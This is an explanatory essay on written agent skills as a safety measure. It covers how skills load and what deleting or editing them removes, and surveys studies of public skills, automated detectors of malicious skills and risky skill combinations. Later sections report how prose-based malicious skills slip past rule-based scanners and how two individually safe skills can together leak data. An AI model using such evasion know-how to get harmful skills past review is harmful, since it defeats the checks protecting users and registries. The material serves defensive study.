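# Written agent skills as a safety measure: inspecting, editing and removing what an agent knows how to do

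## What an agent skill is and where else an agent's know-how sits

An agent skill is a reusable package of know-how for a class of tasks, stored as files that an AI agent can open when it needs them. Most of it is ordinary prose about how to do the task and what to avoid, though some skills also contain code. Because people can read, edit and delete these files, some researchers and developers see skills as a way to control what an agent knows how to do. Whether they are right depends on how agents work and where the rest of their know-how is stored.

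A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. A large model has billions of weights, and a person cannot read them as text. Ordinary use doesn't change them. Any other information the model needs, such as a customer's message or a company rule, must be in its context window as text. The context window is the limited stretch of text that the model can process at once.

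An agent is a language model that acts through software. The model writes a command, the software executes it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, manages its files and loads its skills. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenHands are harnesses, and one model can run in several of them.

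### The contents of a skill

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, a test of how much skills help, define a skill as a reusable, file-based package of procedure for a class of tasks. Only one file is compulsory, and its name is always SKILL.md. An invented example, for the customer-service agent of a small company, could look like this:

```
---
name: invoice-refunds
description: Check and issue refunds on customer invoices. Use when
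  a message mentions a refund, a chargeback or a double payment.
---
# Invoice refunds
1. Find the invoice and confirm that the customer paid it.
2. Run scripts/refund_amount.py with the invoice number and use
   the amount it prints.
3. If the amount is above 200 euros, read APPROVALS.md first.
4. Issue the refund, record the reason and stop.
```

Never refund to an account other than the one that paid.
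```

The same folder holds APPROVALS.md, a page on who must approve large refunds, and refund_amount.py, a short Python program. The lines between the dashes are the skill's metadata. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Agent Skills*, the metadata needs only a name and a description, and the description must cover both what the skill does and when to use it.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a skill more formally as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). C is the applicability condition, a function that takes the agent's observations and goal and returns 1 if the skill fits and 0 if it does not. The policy π takes the observations and the history so far and returns the next action or a call to another skill. T returns 1 when the skill has finished. R is the interface through which other software calls the skill, consisting of a name, parameters and a return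 type. In the refund skill, the description serves as C, the numbered steps and the script make up π, T is the word "stop", and R is little more than the name. The file therefore expresses the functions C and T in English, and the model has to judge whether they apply.

Jiang and colleagues' definition is also the broader of the two, because it allows π to be a neural network trained on examples, which they call opaque and hard to audit. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on GitHub, instead treats skills as external artifacts, in contrast to knowledge encoded in a model's parameters. The safety proposal concerns skills in this narrower sense, since a trained network has no text for a reviewer to read.

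### Loading in stages

An agent may have hundreds of skills installed, and their full text would leave no room for anything else in the context window. Harnesses therefore load skills in stages, a design Anthropic calls progressive disclosure.

Suppose a customer writes that she paid an invoice twice. Before her message arrives, the harness has already put the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing text at the start of the context. According to Anthropic, this takes up about 100 tokens per skill. The model matches her message to the description of the refund skill and issues a command to open SKILL.md. The body of the skill enters the context only at this point and takes up under 5,000 tokens. Following step 2, the model runs the script. The harness returns only what the script prints, say 240 euros, so the code never enters the context. Because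 240 is more than 200, the model also opens APPROVALS.md. It would not have opened that file for a refund of 40 euros, and an unopened file uses no tokens, however long it is.

Every stage after the first depends on a choice by the model. It may fail to match the message to the description, or skip the reference to APPROVALS.md. Jiang and colleagues identify the description as the weak spot, because a wrong or incomplete one can lead the agent to pick the wrong skill or miss the right one. A session's log at least records which files the agent opened. Li and colleagues counted a skill as used only when such a log recorded the agent reading or invoking it.

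Harnesses load skills in different ways. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, Mistral Vibe gives the model a dedicated tool for loading skills, while Pi only lists them in an index, and the model opens a skill's body with its ordinary file-reading tool. Both check whether the user trusts a project before loading skills from its folder.

### Why a script fixes its steps and prose does not

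Step 1 of the refund skill requires the agent to confirm that the customer paid. It doesn't cover a customer who paid half with a gift voucher or used a friend's card, so the model has to resolve these cases, and it may resolve them differently when another customer words the same problem differently. Written instructions enter the model's context and shift what it is likely to produce next. That influence can be strong, but nothing in the file forces the model to carry out step 1 before step 2.

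By contrast, the harness runs the script refund_amount.py in a Python interpreter, which executes the lines in order. If one line subtracts earlier refunds from the total, the interpreter subtracts them every time. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the post that launched the format, gives a similar reason for including a script in the company's PDF skill, which is that extracting a form's fields with code is consistent and repeatable. Jiang and colleagues add that programmers can test code by ordinary methods but cannot test natural-language instructions that way. They also note that scripts break when the services they call change, and that the agent has to choose between a skill's prose and its code when the two conflict.

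A script guarantees only what happens once it is running. The model still chooses whether to run it, which invoice number to pass to it and whether to use the amount it prints. No code enforces the prohibition at the end of the refund skill. To make a payment to a third party's account impossible, the company has to build that limit into the payment tool or the harness's permissions.

Most public skills contain little or no code. Li and colleagues copied 767,430 of them and found that 59.9% consisted of a single file, the SKILL.md. Across the sample, 51.7% of all files were in Markdown, the simple text format that SKILL.md uses, and 6.9% were in Python. Every step in the typical public skill is therefore open to the model's interpretation.

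### The other places where know-how sits

An agent's ability is what the whole system can reliably do on a class of tasks, wherever the know-how is stored. The refund agent has to understand a complaint in English and operate a command line, and both abilities come from the model's weights rather than the refund skill. Similarly, Anthropic says that its model, Claude, was already good at understanding PDFs, and that its PDF skill added ways to manipulate them, such as filling in forms.

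| Place | Who can read it | Who can change it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nobody, as text | Whoever holds the weights and can train or edit them | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Skill instructions | Anyone with access to the folder; the model, once it opens the file | Anyone with write access, sometimes including the agent | Until someone edits or deletes the file |
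| Skill code | Anyone with access who can read code; the model usually sees only the output | As for the instructions | As for the instructions, though it may stop working earlier |
| Stored memory | Whoever runs the store, if the entries are text | The agent and the harness during use; whoever runs the store | From one task to many sessions, depending on the retention rule |
| Tool definitions | The model; whoever can see the harness's configuration | The provider of the tool or the developer of the harness | As long as the harness offers the tool |

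Know-how stored in a model's weights is hard to inspect or change because knowledge, procedure and policy are mixed together there. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers have moved know-how out of models, gives the example of a single outdated fact, such as the name of a head of state. To correct it, a developer has to retrain the model, apply an editing technique or add a further layer of training, and each of these can disturb other capabilities. It is also hard to find out why a model behaved as it did, because the relevant knowledge is spread over billions of parameters. A company that rents a model over the internet usually cannot change the weights at all.

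Who can change a skill file depends on the product. On Anthropic's claude.ai website, a custom skill belongs to one user, and administrators cannot manage it centrally. A skill uploaded through Anthropic's programming interface is available to the whole workspace. Claude Code reads skills from a personal or project folder. Skills do not sync across the three, so a firm may have three versions of its refund skill without noticing. An agent can also edit skills itself. Jiang and colleagues report that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, encourages agents to extend themselves by writing their own code.

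Zhou and colleagues divide stored memory by content into the state of the current task, records of earlier runs, general facts and conventions, and information about particular users. In principle, a memory records what happened or what is true, while a skill describes how to do something, but the boundary is loose. A log of forty successful refunds contains the steps of the refund skill forty times, yet Zhou and colleagues count such a pattern as a skill only once the harness has turned it into explicit guidance. Some memory is also not readable by people. ENGRAM, one system they cite, compresses its memories into numerical representations called latent states.

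A tool definition is the short description of a tool that the harness gives the model, including the tool's name, purpose and accepted inputs. Zhou and colleagues distinguish tools, which expose operations, from skills, which cover how to carry out a class of tasks with those tools. But a tool definition can also contain know-how. If the payment tool's definition includes the rule that refunds above 200 euros need an approval code, the model has that rule even if the refund skill isn't installed.

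Know-how can move between these locations. For example, developers can train the content of a written skill into the weights.

### From Voyager to the public collections

Researchers gave language-model agents libraries of skills before the SKILL.md format existed. The usual example is Voyager, a 2023 system that played Minecraft. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, Voyager wrote its skills as JavaScript functions, tested them in the game, and kept the ones that worked in a library indexed by plain-language descriptions. For each new task, it retrieved the functions whose descriptions were most similar to the task.

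Anthropic introduced Agent Skills on 16 October 2025 and announced the format as an open standard on 18 December 2025. The next day, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Agent Skills* that the specification takes only a few minutes to read and is "quite heavily under-specified". Other developers still adopted it quickly. Nine of the eleven coding agents in *Harness Engineering* support skills in some form, and six of them look for skills in the same standard folder. Install locations still vary widely, however. *@skills* (2026), a survey of public repositories, counts 54 different install directories across agents. It also finds that Amazon's cloud division, Google and Cloudflare now publish official skills for their own services.

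The number of public skills is hard to establish. Li and colleagues counted 37,000 in January 2026 and 2,014,000 in a snapshot from around the end of April. The later figure combines GitHub, marketplace and partner listings, with duplicates removed only within each source, so a skill listed in two sources counts twice. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) gives a better-defined count. On 6 June 2026 the SkillsMP registry, which indexes skill files on GitHub, listed 1,640,440 skills, and the researchers managed to download 1,434,046 of them.

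That is a count of files, and the number of different skills could be much lower. In *GitSkills* (2026), a dataset also collected from GitHub, 50.5% of the files are byte-for-byte copies of another file in the set, because people reuse skills by copying folders. *Skills Are Not Islands* reports only 0.52% identical records. The teams may have covered different repositories or compared different things. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) found 138,133 skills in 20,556 repositories after removing exact duplicates from its own collection. This is best treated as a lower bound, since the search did not reach all of GitHub. The evidence supports only a count of about 1.4 million retrievable files in June 2026, with an unknown share of copies. Growth has been fast by any count. Listings in ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, nearly doubled in 91 days in the first half of 2026,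 according to *After the Party* (2026).

### Scores with and without a skill

To find out what a skill contributes, researchers run the same agent on the same tasks twice. The aided score, A, is how well the agent does when the skill is available. The unaided score, U, is how well it does when they withhold the skill. The gain is the difference. Li and colleagues did this for 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts per task in each condition, and automatic tests decided whether an attempt passed. Their averages give

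gain = A − U = 50.5% − 33.9% = 16.6 percentage points.

The average is probably higher than an ordinary user would see, because the team rejected tasks on which the skills made no measurable difference and chose skills from the best-rated quarter of those available.

All three numbers are specific to one combination of model, harness, skill and task. With Anthropic's Opus 4.7 as the model, the unaided score was almost the same in two harnesses, 43.0% in Claude Code and 42.1% in OpenHands. With the same skills available, the score rose to 61.2% in Claude Code but only 53.1% in OpenHands. "Unaided" here means without the skills written for each task. Li and colleagues left in place any skills that ship with a harness, because they treated those as part of the harness.

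## The case for keeping know-how outside the weights

A positive gain shows that a skill helps an agent do its work. The safety argument needs more than that, because it treats the file as a means of controlling the agent. Its supporters rarely write it out in full, but it rests on six premises:

1. Files can hold the know-how for a task.
2. People can read those files and learn from them what the agent will do.
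3. Changing a file changes the agent's behaviour as intended.
4. Deleting the file, with its copies, removes the ability.
5. The know-how stays in the files and does not move into the weights.
6. Weights allow none of this as cheaply or as surely.

If all six are true, a developer who wants control over an agent should put as much of its know-how as possible into files.

### What each premise requires

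Premise 1 depends on who reads the file. A cake recipe holds the know-how for baking only if the reader can already work an oven, and the refund skill assumes a model that understands English and can run a script. So the premise can be true only of a file and a model together. With a suitable reader, files can hold a good deal of know-how. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports, in an article on skills, that on an 85-task edition of SkillsBench, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku passed 25.2% of the tasks with skills, slightly more than the 23.6% that the larger Claude Opus passed without them.

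Part of Premise 2 is easy to satisfy, since anyone with access can read a SKILL.md. Predicting what the agent will do from that file is harder, because the reader also has to know that the agent will open it, follow it, and do nothing important that it leaves out. Zhou and colleagues liken a skill's specification to a programming interface's documentation rather than its implementation. Documentation describes what software is meant to do, and it can stay wrong for years while the software runs.

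Premise 3 requires that an edit change the agent's behaviour only in the way intended. If the company raises its approval limit from 200 to 300 euros, the agent should stop asking for approval between those amounts and otherwise behave as before. O'Reilly points out that teams can track skills in Git, the standard version-control program, and roll back a bad edit. A rollback restores the text, but it restores the earlier behaviour only if nothing else, such as the agent's memory or the model, has changed in the meantime.

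Ability means what the whole agent can reliably do, so premise 4 is false if the agent still handles refunds after the file is removed. The agent might have old logs to copy from, or the model might already know how businesses issue refunds. Deleting the logs would not remove what the model already knows.

Premise 5 must hold for future models as well as current ones. Developers may train a model on skills deliberately. They may also do it unintentionally, because public skills are on GitHub, which developers have long used as a source of training text. A skill can therefore satisfy premise 5 when a team writes it and stop satisfying it with the next model release.

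Premise 6 makes two comparisons, one about cost and one about sureness. O'Reilly argues that fine-tuning a model (training it further on examples of a task) takes talent, computing power and data, and that the team may have to repeat the work whenever the base model changes. Skills also need checking after such a change, but repairing them takes an edit and another round of tests. Sureness is harder to establish, because a developer who is certain that a file is gone may still not know what the agent can do without it.

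### A strong and a weak version

Each premise of the argument has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, the file is the ability. On the weak reading, the file adds to what the agent could already do, and deleting it removes only that addition.

| Premise | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The file supplies everything specific to the task | The file supplies something the model lacks or does unreliably |
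| 2 | The text shows what the agent will do | The text shows what the file contributes |
| 3 | Behaviour follows the edited text | Edits usually move behaviour in the intended direction |
| 4 | Deletion brings the score close to zero | Deletion brings the score from A down to U |
| 5 | The weights never acquire the ability | The weights do not absorb the increment |
| 6 | Nobody can inspect or remove know-how in weights | Inspection and removal cost less and fail less often with files |

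Suppose two agents both succeed at a task 90% of the time with a written skill. Without it, the first succeeds 5% of the time and the second 75%. Deleting the skill removes a gain of 85 percentage points from the first agent and 15 from the second, so only the first has effectively lost the ability. Removing the gain may be enough for a task like issuing refunds, where the owner wants to correct a procedure, but an agent that can still break into computers 75% of the time after the deletion remains dangerous.

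The weak version also makes premise 4 much easier to satisfy. The gain is defined as what disappears when researchers withhold the skill, so deleting the skill removes the gain, provided no copies remain. Critics can still dispute how large the gain is and whether it includes the part of the ability that caused concern.

O'Reilly comes closest to the strong version. According to the article, a reader of a SKILL.md can understand "exactly why an agent behaves a certain way", which goes beyond premise 2 because that premise only requires the reader to predict the behaviour. The article compares the model to a processor, the harness to an operating system and the skill to an application. Deleting a skill is different from uninstalling a spreadsheet program, however, because a language model, unlike a processor, already knows a lot about accounting. The article also reports that 24 of the 85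 SkillsBench tasks went worse with skills, which suggests that the relation between text and behaviour isn't simple. It makes no claim about what know-how remains after a skill is deleted.

Zhou and colleagues give the fullest academic treatment of the argument, though they defend a weak version of it. They compare a skill to a shopping list, which does not enlarge anyone's memory but replaces the hard task of recalling what to buy with the easy one of recognizing it on paper. Similarly, a model with a skill can select and follow a workflow instead of inventing one. They allow that the model may already have the know-how in principle but use it inconsistently, skipping steps, using tools erratically or stopping at the wrong point. If they are right, an agent that loses its skill becomes less reliable but may still be able to do the task.

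Zhou and colleagues also see advantages in keeping know-how in the weights. A model that answers from its weights needs no lookup, is compact to deploy, and can move from a medical question to a broken program without changes to the software around it. Files share limited space in the context window, and long prompts can make performance worse, partly because models make poor use of material in the middle. A skill can also become outdated, and if the harness fails to connect the skill's instructions to working tools, the skill is still readable but "unusable in practice". Zhou and colleagues would therefore leave flexible reasoning to the model and move procedures that have to run the same way each time into files.

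*Contractual Skills* (Liu, 2026) proposes writing the SKILL.md as a contract with fixed sections for required inputs, permitted actions, points of human approval and so on, so that a reviewer can see at once if one is missing. Liu leaves enforcement to the tools and the harness. To test the format, Liu rewrote eight public skills and compared 1,152 outputs from six models on invented tasks. The rate of critical errors fell from 8.3% to 1.3%, though the only judges were two of the same six models. In a separate test, contract skills scored about the same as ordinary skills with similar information, so the content probably matters more than the headings. In a third test, with simulated tools, skills usually reduced attempts to use high-risk tools, but the effect varied by model. Liu concludes that a contract cannot replace limits in the tools themselves.

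### Earlier arguments for readable systems

The idea is older than the skill format. In 2023, AI safety researchers were debating whether better language-model agents would make AI more or less dangerous. Optimists pointed out that such an agent splits a task into steps people can understand and passes readable text between them, so a person can check the work along the way. They also expected these agents to reach a given level of performance with a weaker model, leaving less of the work to computation that nobody can inspect. Critics replied that developers would get better results by training models end to end on long, complicated tasks, and that the planning would then move inside the model. Some optimists also supported using step-by-step work to produce better behaviour and then training that behaviour into the model, which deliberately gives up premise 5.

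*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the AI safety company Conjecture, asks for much more than readable steps. It calls computation that works without anyone understanding how "Magic", a term that covers most of modern machine learning. It says developers should use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where they use it, much as programmers using the language Rust must label any code that escapes its usual memory checks. By combining simple parts that they understand, developers could then set a limit in advance on what the whole system can do. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* recommends building AI by component, training language models for specific and predictable tasks, and using them sparingly.

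By this standard a skill is only a partial remedy, because it adds a short readable part to a very large unreadable one whose limits remain unknown. Conjecture also admits that its own approach is slower, and its chess example is discouraging because AlphaZero, in some sense the simpler system, is far stronger than Deep Blue, which required a great deal of custom human work.

One reply, *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, raised the question of who can inspect a system. If the developer has to keep it locked away for safety, outsiders must take its safety properties on trust, as they already do with black-box models. The same problem applies to skills, because a company's staff may be able to read its private files easily while customers and regulators learn nothing from them.

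### Removable text and removable weights

The closest technical precedent comes from work on copyright. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) wanted a model that could use copyrighted books and news without training on them, so they trained its weights (1.3 billion parameters) only on public-domain and permissively licensed text. They put the legally risky text in a separate datastore, which the model consults when it runs and from which owners can withdraw their work at any time.

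In the more successful of their two designs, the store lists every token of the risky text together with a numerical representation of the words before it. When the model is about to produce a token, the software looks for stored passages whose preceding words resemble the current ones and notes which tokens came next. It then mixes this evidence with the model's own prediction:

P(y | x) = λ · P_LM(y | x) + (1 − λ) · P_kNN(y | x)

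Here x is the text so far, y is a candidate for the next token, P_LM is the prediction from the weights, P_kNN is the prediction from the store, and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. When a book's owner withdraws it, P_kNN no longer uses its entries. Because P_LM never depended on the book, Min and colleagues can guarantee that the book no longer affects the output.

They demonstrated this with the seven Harry Potter novels, measuring the model's perplexity on each one. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It averaged 12.9 when the store held the other six novels and 16.5 when all seven were removed, close to the 17.4 of the weights alone. Removing the novels therefore reversed 3.6 of the 4.5 points of improvement from the store, and the rest presumably came from other books still in it. Pythia, a model of similar size whose training data included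 the novels, scored 10.1, but its developers could not remove the novels' influence by deleting entries from a store.

This result gives skills only limited support. The guarantee covers the influence of particular texts, which is the weak version of premise 4, and predicting a novel is very different from carrying out a task. Premise 5 holds only because the team controlled everything the weights learned from, and that restriction made the weights worse at predicting text. Across 14 kinds of text, the weights alone averaged a perplexity of 17.3, against 11.4 for Pythia. Most people who write skills start from somebody else's model, trained on far more than they could check. Their files also work more like Min and colleagues' second design, in which the software puts a retrieved passage into the model's context. That design closed 27% of the average gap to Pythia on eight kinds of text, compared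 with 91% for the token-by-token store.

Later work by some of the same researchers complicates premise 6. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) achieved a similar kind of removal inside the weights. Each owner of a private dataset trains a separate block of weights, called an expert, alongside a frozen copy of a shared public model. A router decides which experts process each token. To withdraw a dataset, the operator drops its expert and the matching row of the router, which is guaranteed to remove the dataset's influence without retraining. Adding the experts improved on the public model by an average of 41% across 31 tests.

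Clean deletion is therefore possible without files, but only if someone keeps the material separate before training starts, which the developers of an ordinary model have not done. An expert is still a block of numbers that no reviewer can read, and training one takes far more work than writing a page of instructions. Dropping the expert also leaves in place whatever the public model knows about the same subject. Premise 6 is therefore safest as a claim about models trained in the usual way, and it is stronger as a claim about reading know-how than about deleting it.

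### Two objections

One group of sceptics disputes premise 2. A skill is only one influence on an agent, along with the system prompt, the customer's message, the results of earlier commands and everything the model learned in training. A reviewer who reads the skill file sees none of these. If the agent departs from the skill's instructions, the file doesn't change, so reviewing it gives no warning. Review may even do harm, because a company that has approved a skill has a reason to relax its other checks. A log showing that the agent opened the file doesn't prove that the file guided it, since the agent could have ignored it or taken the right steps for other reasons. The objection also applies to premise 3, because an edit only works if the agent follows the edited text. The strength of the objection depends on how closely agents follow their skills when tested.

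The other objection is to premise 4. A person can review the refund skill because it is only a few lines long, and it can be that short because the model can already read English, do arithmetic and recognize an invoice. A file containing the whole ability would be too long for anyone to check, so the easier a skill is to review, the more of the ability must lie outside it. Better models make the problem worse, because they need less help and may be able to write the missing file themselves. Public training text probably covers many of the abilities people would most like to delete, such as hacking, so the unaided score for those could be high from the start. Over time, the objection also applies to premise 5 if developers train models on the skills their agents use.

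Defenders argue that in some cases deleting a skill file does remove the know-how. No public training text contains a firm's private approval limits, so a model without the file cannot supply them from memory. O'Reilly also reports that in SkillsBench, agents that wrote their own guidance before starting a task did no better than agents with none, which suggests that the human-written skills contained something the models could not readily produce. That result applies only to the models tested, so unaided scores have to be measured again for each new model.

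## What a reviewer can learn from reading a skill

The first half of premise 2, that people can read a skill and learn from it, seems clearly true for a file as short as the refund skill. But a reviewer learns only what the author wrote down, and authors leave a lot out. A careful reviewer would read the description, the body of SKILL.md, the other files and scripts, the permissions and finally the version history. Studies of public skills give a fair idea of what the reviewer would find.

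### The description and the body

A poor description can mislead the reviewer as well as the model. If the refund skill could also cancel subscriptions but its description mentioned only refunds, neither would learn about the cancellations from the description.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCT*, scored 4,098 public skills on nine measures of quality, each from 0 to 1. The match between description and body had the lowest average, 0.565. The formula for this match counts shared words and phrases, so a low score may only mean that the skill's author used different words in the two places. Three people who rated 140 of the skills gave the match an average of 0.919, compared with 0.567 from the formula. Sun and colleagues explain that the raters accepted a description if it broadly conveyed the task, even when it matched the instructions poorly in detail. That is reasonable, but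 a reviewer who does the same could miss an extra function that the description doesn't mention.

Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026), in *From Registry to Repository*, closely read the bodies of 180 skills, ten from each of 18 areas of software engineering. All of them stated their purpose, 68% included a workflow, 50% advice on handling failures, 45% prohibitions and 33% ways of checking the output. The team sampled every area equally, so these figures don't estimate the shares among all public skills. Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, found error handling in only 18.5% of 238 SKILL.md files, each from a different popular repository. They classified files by their main headings, which can miss a warning inside a longer section, whereas Gao and colleagues could give one passage several labels.

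Many skills don't cover what happens when something goes wrong. A reviewer of the refund skill would notice that it has no instructions for when the payment system is down. The reviewer would then know that the author left that decision to the model, but not what the model will do. Liu describes a similar gap in business skills, which may include an instruction to read the customer's records without specifying which ones the agent needs or what to do if some are missing.

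Hong and colleagues also collected advice on writing skills from 29 online sources and turned it into a list of 26 defects, which they call skill smells. The average file had 10.5 of them, and only one of the 238 had none. In 94% of files, nothing discouraged the agent from talking itself out of a required step, and 77% gave it no way to ask a person for help. They used a language model to look for 21 of the 26 defects. On 53 files they had labelled by hand, about a fifth of the model's reports were wrong, and it missed about a fifth of the real defects.

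These numbers are easy to overinterpret. Twenty of the 26 defects are omissions, so a short, sensible skill can have a dozen defects. Hong and colleagues also took the effects on agents from earlier literature rather than measuring them.

### Files that load later

If APPROVALS.md names a manager who left last year and refund_amount.py has a rounding error, a reviewer who reads only SKILL.md will approve the skill with both errors in it. A reviewer has to read every file that any customer's message might lead the agent to open, even though the model can skip the files it doesn't need.

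Gao and colleagues collected 18,463 skills from the registry skills.sh and 23,199 from ordinary software projects on GitHub. Of the registry skills, 31.0% had a folder of reference documents and 14.4% had a folder of scripts. For the GitHub skills, the shares were 17.0% and 8.4%.

Reading a skill is usually manageable. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in a study also titled *Agent Skills*, measured 40,285 skills that skills.sh listed on 5 February 2026. The median SKILL.md had 1,414 tokens, which takes a few minutes to read, and 90% had no more than 3,935. The longest had 116,239, about the length of a novel.

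Reviewers can read and test a script like any other program. They should read the instructions as raw text, because a formatted view can hide comments that the model still receives. Material outside the skill's folder is harder to review. A skill may tell the agent to install a package or consult a web page. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that an installation command alone rarely shows whether the installed software is harmful. A web page can also change after the review. Unless the company keeps its own fixed copy of such material, the agent may use something nobody has reviewed.

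### Permissions and risky actions

An author can list a skill's pre-approved tools in an optional field called allowed-tools. Gao and colleagues found the field in 15.0% of registry skills and 12.5% of project skills. When the field is missing, the reviewer has to work out from the instructions what access the skill needs. Yang and colleagues note that scripts can run with the agent's own privileges, so even a complete list may not limit the skill. The reviewer also has to check the harness's settings to know what a faulty script could reach.

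Ling and colleagues had a language model rate the risk of the 40,285 public skills in their dataset, using each skill's name, description and SKILL.md and assuming the worst plausible use. It rated 54% as safe, 5% as a privacy risk, 30% as a moderate risk (usually because they change something) and 9% as critical. Critical skills include those that can run arbitrary commands or handle passwords, and they made up 14% of software engineering skills, the highest share of any category. A skill can get a high rating for being powerful without being malicious, as the refund skill probably would because it moves money. The model never saw the scripts, so the ratings could miss risks that appear only in code.

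The same study found that, ignoring capitals and punctuation, 46.3% of the listings shared a name with at least one other listing. Approval of a skill called "invoice-refunds" is therefore of little use unless the reviewer records exactly which copy it covers.

### Version history as an audit record

A skill kept in Git has a record of who changed each line and when, often with a note explaining why. If someone raised a skill's refund limit from 200 to 2,000 euros in March, an auditor can find the edit and ask that person about it. Retraining a model leaves no comparable record, because an auditor couldn't tell from a list of changed weights what the model had learned.

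Gao and colleagues followed 16,244 software-engineering skills in projects for the year up to 4 May 2026, and 58.8% received at least one update. They looked more closely at 256 skills with no known registry source and found that additions outnumbered removals by 6.1 to 1, so the text a reviewer has to read tends to grow.

Updates don't necessarily fix the defects a reviewer would object to. Hong and colleagues ran their defect detector on 1,199 versions of 142 SKILL.md files, covering 35 weeks from October 2025 to June 2026. No defect became less common. The shares of files with defects rose over the whole period, but about half the files didn't exist for the first 18 weeks, so files added later may account for much of the rise. Once the sample included all 142 files, the shares stayed level.

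A copied skill's history does not show later changes to the original. Gao and colleagues matched 2,462 project skills to registry originals by name and text similarity, and 1,841 were nearly identical to their originals. More than half of the 2,462 never changed after someone copied them, and for 40.2% of these unchanged copies, the original had since changed. An auditor who reads such a copy sees a short, tidy history and may miss a correction that the original's author made months ago.

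### How accurate reviews are

Public registries receive too many skills for people to read, so several rely on automated detectors. Yang and colleagues tested six of these on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven collections. Some detectors use fixed rules to search for suspicious words and code, while others ask a language model to judge the skill. The table shows some of the results. The Qwen3.6 model in the table is a small open-weight model, and GPT-5.4 is a commercial one from OpenAI.

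| Detector | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security, rules only | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, rules only | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector with GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |
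| skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 30.8% |

Fixed rules do badly when the harm is in the meaning of ordinary sentences. In a collection whose malicious skills were mostly prose, skill-scanner's rules caught 7.5% of them, and adding the language model Qwen3.6 raised that to 96.8%. *SkillsMetric* (2026) found the same weakness using 266 malicious skills made for testing. Attacks in code set off several checks, while attacks in meaning set off few or none. Language models are therefore better than fixed rules for reviewing skills, which are mostly prose. They are also cheap, since skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 cost about a tenth of a cent per skill.

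Even a low rate of false alarms is a burden when malicious skills are rare. An earlier study confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 public ones. If skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 performed as well on that collection as in the test, it would catch 146 of the 157 and flag about 6,200 harmless skills, or 42 for every malicious one it caught. This estimate is rough because the harmless skills in the test were not a random sample of public ones. On ClawHub, skillspector warns even more often. It advises against installing 45.8% of the skills it has analysed, so users will learn to ignore its warnings.

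Detectors wrongly flag harmless skills for different reasons. Of the 2,790 mistaken findings that Yang and colleagues examined, 36% concerned access to passwords, settings or local files, which many legitimate skills need. Another 12% concerned a supposed mismatch between a skill's declared and actual behavior. In 43% of those cases the mismatch was real but not malicious, such as an overstated function, and in 39% the detector was wrong or had too little evidence. These counts cover only harmless skills that a detector had blocked, so they don't show how many misdescribed skills get through.

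In about three quarters of the cases where a detector with a language model let a malicious skill pass (934 of 1,243), the detector had recorded the harmful content but rated it too low or dismissed it, so more accurate assessment of that content would have helped more than closer reading.

Human judgement isn't a reliable standard either. When Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills from the earlier study, they considered only 95 clearly malicious. They judged the rest harmless, risky but without bad intent, or impossible to classify. Two teams of specialists who could read the text disagreed on about four in ten skills.

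Results elsewhere depend heavily on the test. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports a detector that missed 20 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 harmless ones. The harmless skills were generated for the test, however, and the paper warns that real ones would be harder. *SkillGate* (2026) wrongly flagged 1.13% of 1,500 harmless files and missed 23.1% of the malicious ones. In *AgentTrap* (2026), the best third-party scanner flagged 50 of 91 malicious tasks.

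A reviewer can also run the skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and watch what it does. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), evidence from such runs improved detection more than any other addition, and the full system wrongly flagged five of 60 harmless skills. But the reviewer sees only what happens during the run, and may miss a skill that misbehaves only with a particular customer's data or after a delay.

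### Several skills together

Reviewers normally approve one skill at a time, but an agent may have dozens available in the same session. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) gives the example of a research assistant that can only read files and a helper that can only send data over the network. Neither breaks a rule against leaking data on its own, but an agent with both can read a confidential file and send it out. The paper therefore argues that reviewers should assess the whole set of installed skills together.

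The number of possible combinations grows quickly. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) defines the capability space of a skill as every ordered sequence of one or more of its capabilities, using each at most once. For a skill with m capabilities, the number of sequences is

N(m) = m!/(m − 1)! + m!/(m − 2)! + … + m!/0!

Suppose the research assistant can list files and read them, and the helper can format a message and send it. Each skill has two capabilities and therefore N(2) = 2 + 2 = 4 sequences, so separate reviews cover eight. Together they have four capabilities and N(4) = 4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64 sequences, of which 56 appear in neither review. Most of the 56 are pointless or harmless, and the formula does not measure how likely an agent is to attempt any of them. But it does show why two skills that are safe separately may be unsafe together, even though every skill in a safe combination is itself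 safe.

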